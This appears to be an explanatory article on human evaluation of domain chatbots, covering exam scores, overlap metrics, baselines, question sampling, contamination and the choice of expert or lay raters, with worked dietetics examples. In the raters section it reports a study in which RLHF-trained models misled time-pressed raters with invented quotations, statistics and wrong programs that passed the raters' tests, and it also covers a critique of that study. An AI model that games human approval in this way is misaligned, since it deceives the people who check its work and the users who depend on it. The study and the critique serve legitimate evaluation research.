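# Human evaluation of instruction-tuned language models on domain questions

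## What a human evaluation of a domain chatbot measures

In a human evaluation of a chatbot, people read a language model's answers and judge how good they are. Developers run these evaluations on chatbots for medicine, law, finance and other specialised fields, where answering a question takes training and marking the answer takes nearly as much. The results record what a particular group of people, following particular instructions, thought of particular answers. They do not measure what happens to a patient or client who follows the advice, and they apply to other questions only to the extent that those questions resemble the ones in the test.

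Nearly all domain chatbots are instruction-tuned models. A language model is first trained only to predict the next word of a text, and at that stage it may well continue a question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained the model on those answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. Finally, the first model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model towards higher scores.

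Developers of a domain chatbot can repeat only the first step, using material from their own field. Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*, did so with 7,305 meal records from a weight-management app and dietitians' replies to the users. Nakamura, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, tuned Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, on Japan's standard food composition tables.

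### Exam scores and word overlap

The easiest way to test specialist knowledge is a multiple-choice exam, which a computer can mark. Good chatbots pass these easily. Nakamura and colleagues cite a test in which three proprietary models each scored above 88% on 1,050 multiple-choice questions for the US registered dietitian exam, well over the human pass mark. But unlike a client's question, an exam question lists the right answer among its options. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes the options as recognition cues, which free-text questions lack. Models sometimes pick the right option even when key parts of the question are missing, according to *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026).

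*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answer options raise accuracy by testing seven models on the same 1,035 diagnostic cases with and without them. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Without options, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 79% to 25% on one set of dermatology cases, and GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 84.8% on another. GPT-5-mini also graded the free-text diagnoses that simple matching could not settle. Two physicians reviewed a sample of its decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, so the 57.0% is more likely too high than too low. However, most of the seven models were small or mid-sized, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the strongest current models may lose less accuracy without options.

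By contrast, *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) reports that across 23 models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hospital records correlated at about 0.95 with accuracy on the same questions answered in free text and marked by another language model. The two findings are compatible because a correlation measures how models compare with one another, and it would stay just as high if every model lost twenty points in free text. Exam scores can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but they do not show whether the top model's answers are good enough to give to a client.

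A free-text answer also contains much that an exam doesn't cover. In the clinical benchmark *ClinEdge* (2026), choosing the right option is necessary for a pass but not sufficient. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a dietetics answer can be medically safe in a broad sense and still give the wrong sodium target or portion size. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* reports that when nutrition experts checked diet plans from an older version of ChatGPT, the rate of agreement with clinical guidelines ranged from 55.5% (for muscle loss in old age) to 73.3% (for fatty liver disease).

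Another cheap method compares the chatbot's answer with an expert's reference answer and counts the words they share. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in the answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L, a common version of the ROUGE metric from research on summaries, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Suppose a client with kidney disease has to restrict potassium, and the reference reads "limit potassium, avoid bananas". The answer "no need to limit potassium or avoid bananas" could harm the client, yet it contains all four reference words in order. The sound answer "Choose apples, berries or grapes instead" contains none of them.

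Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that such metrics suit short answers with few acceptable wordings and are less useful when many different answers would be right. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Sovrano AI, compared the metrics with expert scores on 32 business questions. The experts' average scores for six models ranged from 3.10 to 4.15 out of 5, but five of the six had ROUGE scores of 0.41 or 0.43, and the model with the highest BLEU score ranked third with the experts. For individual answers, the correlation with expert scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE, which is too weak to choose a model by.

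Dai and colleagues ran into the same problem in dietetics. Their model, tuned on dietitians' real replies, scored higher on ROUGE-L than GPT-4 and two other general models because its phrasing was closer to a dietitian's. But four dietitians who did not know the source of each text rated its replies clearly less complete than human experts' replies, and the general models' replies more complete than the experts'. The tuned model scored lower than the general ones on BLEU, so a developer's choice of overlap metric would have decided which model looked better. Dai and colleagues used these metrics only to measure similarity of phrasing.

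Overlap metrics work for some questions. *CUS-QA* (2025) found correlations above 0.85 between these metrics and human judgements of whole systems, on factual questions whose answers consist largely of names. A question about which foods contain vitamin B12 is somewhat like that, unlike a request for a week of meals that suits a client's illness, budget and medicines.

### The parts of an evaluation

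Someone who knows the field has to read answers of that kind. An evaluation also needs questions, systems that answer them, raters, a form for recording the raters' verdicts, and a calculation that turns the verdicts into a result. Changing any of these can change the result even if the chatbot stays the same.

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model, F, to answer questions about dietetics. It wants to know whether F does better than B, a strong general model with no special training in the subject. The company collects 200 questions and has both models answer each one. For each pair of answers, three dietitians each pick the better one or call a tie. The company then calculates how often F wins across the 600 verdicts.

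B is the baseline, the system or person whose answers are compared with the tested model's. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Nakamura and colleagues used the untuned version of their model as the baseline. Three registered dietitians assessed answers to 30 questions, and the average number they found appropriate rose from 18 before tuning to 27 after. This is good evidence that the tuning helped, but it doesn't show whether a stronger general model would have done as well without tuning, which is what the company with model F is asking.

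### Three kinds of verdict

Raters can give their verdicts in three forms. The examples below concern a client with kidney disease who asks whether bananas are still allowed.

| Verdict | What the rater does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Reads two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie | "F's answer is better than B's." |
| Score on a scale | Reads one answer and gives it a number | "F's answer gets 4 out of 5 for completeness." |
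| Rubric | Reads one answer and marks each item on a written list as met or not met | "Mentions the client's latest potassium result: met. Names two lower-potassium fruits: not met." |

A pairwise comparison can pick up small differences, but it doesn't show how good either answer is. One model can beat another on a question where both answers are dangerous. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since *n* models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two models need one comparison per question, and six need fifteen. Raters can compare answers overall or on one aspect at a time. Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians which answer was better overall, and also which was more accurate, which was clearer and which was more personal to the client.

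Scores on a scale show how good an answer is, provided the raters agree on what the numbers mean. *ClinEdge* describes each point on its scale, where 5 means fully correct and complete, 3 means broadly accurate but incomplete, and 1 means fundamentally incorrect. Its graders score free-text answers on four dimensions, with clinical reasoning counting for 30% of the total. They also pass or fail each answer separately, based on whether it would be acceptable care if someone acted on it as written.

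With a rubric, part of the judgement happens earlier, when somebody writes the list of items. The items can be general. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agreement with clinical guidelines in health care. Items can also be specific to one question, as in the *EuroExec* study, where experts wrote between five and ten requirements for each question they contributed. An answer can meet every item and still contain an error nobody thought to list. Papers also use these terms differently. Arnal and colleagues use "rubric" for a set of five 1-to-5 scales and call their list of requirements a checklist, so it helps to look at what the raters filled in.

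In their study, experts applied all three forms to the same answers, and the gaps between models were modest on the scales and checklists but large in the rankings. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 4.14 out of 5 on the scales and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 3.91. On the checklists, they scored 61.9% and 58.4%, with a partly met requirement counting as half. But when the experts ranked the six models' answers to each question, Fable 5 came first 49.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 22.5%. Only one answer can come first, so a small but steady advantage turns into a large difference in wins. The rankings alone would not have shown that even the best model fell well short of the experts' requirements.

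The usual summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Reports must state how they count ties, since different rules give different win rates for the same verdicts. The number of systems compared also affects how to interpret the figure. When raters choose between two answers and never declare a tie, a model as good as its rival wins half the time. In the *EuroExec* study, the "win rate" is the share of questions on which a model came first out of six, so an average model would win about 17%.

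### From hired labellers to automatic judges

Much of this practice goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a test to screen them for sensitivity to harmful text and to the preferences of different groups. The main measure was how often these labellers preferred a model's output to that of a mid-strength baseline model. Labellers also gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made up facts. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labellers had to infer what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may sometimes have inferred wrongly.

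Human raters are slow and expensive. In the *EuroExec* study, one expert needed around five hours to assess all six answers to a question, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. This makes it appealing to use an automatic judge, a language model that gives the verdict a human rater would otherwise give. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this idea. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models their own question and vote for the better answer.

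On MT-Bench, 58 people and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. On votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time, excluding ties. The headline result, that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, was a major reason automatic judging became standard. *FairJudge* (2026) still lists MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena first among frameworks for automatic judging.

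The average covers a wide range of agreement between GPT-4 and people, from about 70% when the models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. A company that compares a fine-tuned model with a strong general one will probably see agreement near the lower end, where a judge's mistakes can decide the outcome.

The study by Zheng and colleagues also did not test specialist questions with specialist raters. A typical item asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Some knowledge questions covered professional subjects, such as the links between GDP, inflation and unemployment, but raters received questions at random rather than according to their expertise. Zheng and colleagues called the raters experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than ordinary crowd workers. They also noted that the study largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance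 and creativity into one verdict. In dietetics these qualities can differ within one answer, since a fluent and detailed answer may contain a wrong figure for potassium. More than a year later, Szymanski and colleagues still described the validity of automatic judges as uncertain for instructions that require specialised knowledge, and they recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to test it.

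## Choosing the questions and the system to compare against

The 200 questions for model F could come from logs of client questions, from dietitians who write new ones, or from a public benchmark (a test set anyone can download). The source affects how closely the test resembles real use, how likely a model is to have already trained on the questions, and how much they cost.

| Source of questions | Realism | Risk that a model has seen them | Cost |
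|---|---|---|---|
| Logged user queries | High, for users of that tool | Low while the logs stay private | Low to collect; removing personal details takes work |
| Questions written by experts | Depends on how well the writers know the users | Low until someone publishes them | High, because experts need paying |
| Public benchmark | Varies; exam questions are the least realistic | High | Almost nothing |

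Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took their questions from the logs of OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers American doctors' clinical questions. Many are short, such as one about what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass and another that reads only "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". An exam question would usually supply a patient's age, symptoms and test results.

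Logs need cleaning before use. Feng and colleagues removed messages that might identify a patient, came from the middle of a conversation, or were not in English, along with requests for translation or paperwork. This left only opening questions in English about clinical decisions. A language model then reworded each question slightly to protect privacy.

The questions in a log also depend on which tool collected them, since people take different problems to different chatbots. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. A set of OpenEvidence queries may contain few of those cases.

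A company without a product has no logs, so it may need to ask experts for questions. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), 145 Kenyan nurses wrote 7,606 clinical scenarios modelled on patients they see. These nurses would also be the ones putting such questions to a chatbot. Feng and colleagues warn that invented questions tend to oversimplify the clinical situation, a mistake a specialist can easily make when imagining what a client might ask.

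The two most common public benchmarks in medicine are MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from doctors. They cost little to use and allow comparison with published scores, but a popular benchmark eventually becomes too easy. In September 2026 a model from OpenEvidence got every MedQA question right, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026), so a better model could not score higher.

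### Sampling by topic and difficulty

A random sample of logged questions will mostly cover common topics. Suppose 70% of clients' questions are about weight loss, 20% about diabetes and 10% about kidney disease. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 on kidney disease, too few for a reliable result on the topic where a wrong answer could do the most harm. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the company sorts the questions by topic and draws a set number from each.

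Mwaniki and colleagues sorted their scenarios into 12 categories of nursing work and took 46 from each, except palliative care and critical care. Those had only 18 and 29 scenarios, so they used all of them, for a total of 507.

When each topic contributes the same number of questions, a plain average doesn't reflect everyday use. Suppose F wins 60% of comparisons on weight loss, 50% on diabetes and 30% on kidney disease. The plain average is 47%, which makes F look slightly worse than B. Weighting each topic by its share of real questions gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 55%, so F does better than B on the mix of questions clients ask. The company should report both the weighted figure and the figure for each topic, because the weighted figure alone doesn't show F's serious weakness on kidney disease.

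Easy questions produce many ties, so test designers often add hard ones. HealthBench Professional is a newer OpenAI benchmark of 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, and about a third of the examples came from doctors looking for models' weaknesses. Such a set helps separate strong systems, but a score on it is weak evidence of how often a system fails in ordinary use. Hard questions can also favour one system. If the dietitians choose questions because B got them wrong, F will look better than it is.

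### Keeping test questions out of training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer that it could not have worked out, which makes its score higher than it would be on new questions.

The company can keep the test questions out of its own model's training data. It should set them aside before tuning starts, search the training data for near-copies, and split the data by client rather than by message, because one client may ask almost the same thing several times. B is harder to check because developers rarely disclose their training data. The safest questions for B are private or very recent. Doctors typed the questions in Feng and colleagues' set between 7 and 14 June 2026, and raters began comparing the answers on 16 June, so there was no time to train the general models on them.

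Publishing the questions afterwards lets other people check the work, but it also lets future models train on them. Feng and colleagues published all their questions, answers and ratings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes a compromise in which evaluators disclose the source and difficulty of their questions and how they tested for contamination, but don't have to release questions still in use.

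### What each baseline tests

The choice of baseline can greatly change how good a model looks. An early example is LIMA, a general chatbot that Meta researchers tuned on 1,000 examples in 2023. Raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, in 65%.

To find out what tuning achieved, the company should compare F with the same model before tuning. Any other baseline would differ from F in more than tuning. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns against concluding that medical tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall capability.

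To find out whether tuning was worth the money, the company should compare its model with the best general model that its customers could buy instead, which changes every few months. *GastroGPT* describes a gastroenterology chatbot that a blinded expert panel scored 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. By the time the study appeared in August 2025, Google had dropped the Bard name and all three companies had released stronger models, so the comparison could no longer help a hospital decide what to use.

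An expert's answer is the right baseline for deciding whether a chatbot is fit for a job that people now do. Google took this approach with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from 2023. For 1,066 consumer health questions, physicians compared the model's answers with those of other physicians, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria.

The result of a comparison with experts depends on who the experts are and how they worked. In the Kenyan study, the human answers came from 51 doctors, 27 of whom had less than a year's experience. They wrote by hand, typically took 10 to 15 minutes per scenario, and did not see the marking criteria. Six family physicians with at least ten years' experience rated how well the answers followed medical guidelines. The doctors' answers averaged 2.86 out of 5, while the five models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. This comparison is useful for Kenyan clinics,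 where junior doctors often advise the nurses, but it doesn't show that the models match an experienced family physician. A doctor's answer cost US$3.35 in paid time, and a model's cost between 0.8 and 1.7 cents.

OpenAI gave the doctors in HealthBench Professional unlimited time and internet access, which makes them a stronger baseline than a hurried junior doctor. They scored 43.7, against 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, although OpenAI built both the test and the product. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, and these details matter just as much in medicine or law.

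A weak or outdated model makes a poor baseline because nearly every model beats it. A very strong one can also be a poor choice when many models are ranked by comparison with it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models by comparing them all with a single baseline, and repeated this with each model as the baseline. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of them, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those 500 gave no information about how the others ranked. Mid-ranked baselines generally produced more accurate rankings. The study used language models as judges and general questions, but a question on which the baseline beats every other model is just as uninformative when the raters are human.

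The company can still use a strong B. It wants to know how F compares with B, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing directly when there is a natural baseline, and comparing every pair when there are three models or fewer. For F, its untuned version and B, that means 600 comparisons on 200 questions. Skipping the comparison between F and B is risky because even if F beats its untuned version and the untuned version beats B, evaluators may still prefer B to F.

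### General models against clinical tools

Questions, baselines and testing conditions can all be disputed, as a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 shows. Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York and the University of Texas at Austin compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of a widely used medical reference work, with leading general-purpose models.

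The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and no doctor rated any of them. GPT-5 scored highest on HealthBench with 97.0%, compared with 75.2% for UpToDate and 74.3% for OpenEvidence.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the design circular because OpenAI had developed the benchmark, the judge and the winning model. A model trained towards OpenAI's idea of a good answer would have an advantage even if it had never seen the questions. The reviewer also objected that both benchmarks were public, so the general models could have been trained on them. Another of the reviewer's objections was that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general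 models through an API, a connection for software. A website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short.

In response, the researchers ran a new test with 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. They gave the queries to six systems: the two clinical tools, newer versions of the three general models, and the AI summary in Google Search. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 annotations. On HealthBench, a panel of three models from different companies replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table combines the doctors' mean scores with the final benchmark results, which come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

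| System | Doctors' mean score (1 to 4) | HealthBench (out of 100) | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 79.3 | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 88 | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 77 | 90.2% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 62.6 | 89.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 61.3 | 88.4% |

All twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Between 89% and 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy when most scores are 3 or 4. With 300 annotations per system, much of this disagreement averages out, so the study is better evidence about which group of systems the doctors preferred than about the quality of any one answer.

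The doctors' ratings address most of the circularity objection because they involved no OpenAI benchmark or judge. The private queries address contamination. Some circularity remains in the HealthBench results because the three judges were also among the models tested, and the researchers now describe those results as supplementary.

Another weakness of the public benchmark results is that the researchers collected new answers from the general models in February 2026 but kept the clinical tools' answers from the previous autumn. OpenEvidence's MedQA score was the same in both versions of the study, yet its HealthBench score fell from 74.3 to 62.6. If the answers were the same, the drop of nearly 12 points must have come from the new judges or some other change in the scoring.

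The objection about websites and APIs also remains, although the researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because layout and wordiness are part of what a doctor gets from each product. That decision matters for OpenEvidence, whose lowest score was 2.84 for clarity. The researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. However, in optional notes on low-scoring answers, the doctors recorded 12 safety-critical omissions by OpenEvidence and two to four by each general model.

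UpToDate's result is harder to interpret because it declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models declined 1% to 3%. If every refusal received the lowest score, UpToDate's remaining answers would have averaged about 3.7, roughly the same as Gemini's. An evaluation should therefore report refusals separately and state how they affect the average.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction. Spichak reports that the company accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for its API to build a competing product and it had refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

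### The opposite result

Later in June, Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence outperformed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their main test, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 OpenEvidence queries, each in the doctor's own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses, while GPT-5.5's share of wins was 21.1 points lower than its share of losses.

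Feng and colleagues suggest that the source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU questions came from doctors who had chosen to ask a version of GPT, while Feng's team used questions from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. A company that tunes its product for its users would hope to do well on their questions.

But the questions can't easily explain all of it. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still won on accuracy, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points). In the NYU study, OpenEvidence came fourth of five on HealthBench. The two studies also differed in the versions they tested, in how they accessed OpenEvidence (Feng and colleagues had API access) and in how raters gave their verdicts. Nobody can separate these effects without rerunning the tests, and the NYU team released only sample questions.

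Neither study had an ideal sponsor or setting. The researchers behind the later study have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU raters all came from one institution. The company with model F would do better to draw its questions from the people who will use F, since a win on another service's questions may not carry over.

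### Fair conditions

The fair way to run a comparison depends on whether the company wants to compare products or models. A product test should leave each system's hidden instructions, search tools and layout as they are, because clients use the finished product. A test of tuning should hold everything else constant.

**Prompts.** Mwaniki and colleagues told all five models, in the same words, to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. Identical wording helps, but it can still favor F if F's developers spent weeks finding instructions that suit it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that instructions tailored to each general model might have improved its answers. B should receive the same information as F and a similar amount of prompt development, done on questions outside the test set.

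**Retrieval.** Some chatbots look up documents before answering. If F can search a library of dietetics guidelines and B can't, F may win because of the library. Adding a version of B that can search the same library would show how much the tuning contributes. In both OpenEvidence studies, the general models had web search switched on.

Doctors in Feng and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer answers. When Gemini's answer was longer, its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 6.1 points, but when it was shorter, its losses exceeded its wins by 25.5 points. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may account for some of its poor result. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so a strict word limit can remove a real advantage. In a test of tuning, the company can give both models the same target length. In a product test, it can leave length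 alone and report results separately for longer and shorter answers. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

**Versions.** Developers update chatbots often, sometimes without notice. The company should record each model's exact version, the date it answered, the full prompt, the search settings and the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues recorded the date, 15 June 2026. The company should also collect all the answers within a few days, so that it compares versions of F and B from about the same time.

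## Choosing the raters

The company now has 200 questions with two answers to each, and it needs people to judge them. Who should judge depends on what the company will use the results to decide. It needs dietitians to find out whether F's advice is correct and safe, because clients are unlikely to notice a wrong potassium limit. If it wants to know whether clients can understand and use the advice, it has to ask clients, because a dietitian already knows what a phosphate binder is and won't be cooking the meals.

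Raters fall into three groups. An expert is a qualified practitioner in the question's field, such as a registered dietitian for nutrition questions. A near-expert has trained in a related field, such as nursing. A lay rater has no relevant training. Many lay raters in published studies are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Experts are much rarer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) cites an overview of human evaluations of machine-written text in which only 28% of studies used domain experts.

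### What lay raters miss

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 are usually cited as evidence that non-experts overrate fluent answers. The models they tested are long out of date, but the raters' mistakes are still instructive.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied chatbots built cheaply by training open models on answers collected from ChatGPT. For each of 255 prompts, Mechanical Turk workers compared an unlabelled answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitation model. The study used 71 workers, with three judging each pair and the majority deciding. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered the larger model's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

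The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's manner. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, the imitation also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. One imitation answered a technical question about machine learning with the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but its content was completely wrong. However, no expert marked the 255 pairs, and the factual test used other questions, so we can't tell from the study how many errors the workers overlooked.

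*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares how often crowd workers and the researchers found factual errors in model answers. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers on Prolific marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

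| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When the models were given no instruction about tone, the workers found about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. When the answers were assertive, the workers found less than a tenth as many. The researchers' percentages for the two styles, 20.3% and 24.6%, are each based on only about 60 answers, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The gap between the workers and the researchers is far too large to be chance, though Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

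These were everyday subjects, such as how to make sloe gin, and the workers could have looked up the facts, so ignorance was probably not the whole problem. Checking takes effort and seems less necessary when an answer is confident, so a dietitian in a hurry could make the same mistake.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested raters who were short of time. They used reinforcement learning to train models to score higher on an automatic stand-in for human approval in two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing programs. People judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 story raters came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question. The program raters were ten computing and engineering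 students, who had ten minutes per program.

The training barely changed how often the models' answers were right, but raters approved them more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on the stories and 14 on the programs. The next table shows how often raters accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
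| Stories, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in the effort. Those judging stories used their full three minutes, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But the trained models supported wrong answers with invented but convincing quotations and statistics, and some of the wrong programs passed every test the raters devised.

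Later work casts doubt on part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the original code. During training, the software cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average length. By their estimate, this left too little text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model that can't work out the right answer and is rewarded for sounding plausible can improve only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern disappeared. They tried this in one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

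The criticism concerns how the models became persuasive. It leaves open how often ordinary training has this effect, but capable raters with an incentive to be right still accepted most of the wrong answers about stories. The average story was nearly 4,000 words long, far too long to read carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so nobody knows how much better the same raters would have done with an hour.

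### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same conversations

None of those studies compared lay raters with independent specialists. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate the same 200 conversations, in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questionnaire, for a total of 21 questions. Raters judged, for example, how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions and how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave.

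The researchers measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Across the 21 questions, the median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the values in its table have a median of 0.33.) The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

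The most striking disagreement was over replies that the experts considered dismissive. In 48% of the conversations with such replies, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. For example, one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated a particular person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed with them, while the other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

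The 48% is the share of conversations in which at least one crowd worker made this mistake, not the error rate of a typical worker. Between 2 and 11 workers rated each conversation, usually about three, and the chance that at least one makes a mistake grows with their number. If each of three workers independently made this mistake one time in five, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of conversations.

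Other features of the study favoured the experts and the model. The three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement. Gemini's prompt explained empathic communication and gave three examples with experts' scores, while most of the crowd workers had little or no training. The study also compared Gemini's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, so the figures of 0.60 and 0.58 don't show that Gemini was as good as an expert.

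Brief training helped crowd workers on only some questions. Eight Upwork workers received up to an hour of training, and feedback on 100 practice ratings, before they rated one of the collections. Their agreement with the experts on whether a reply explored the other person's feelings was 0.51, while the experts' agreement with each other was between 0.74 and 0.84. But on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the workers' agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the agreement between any two experts.

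### What experts can't judge
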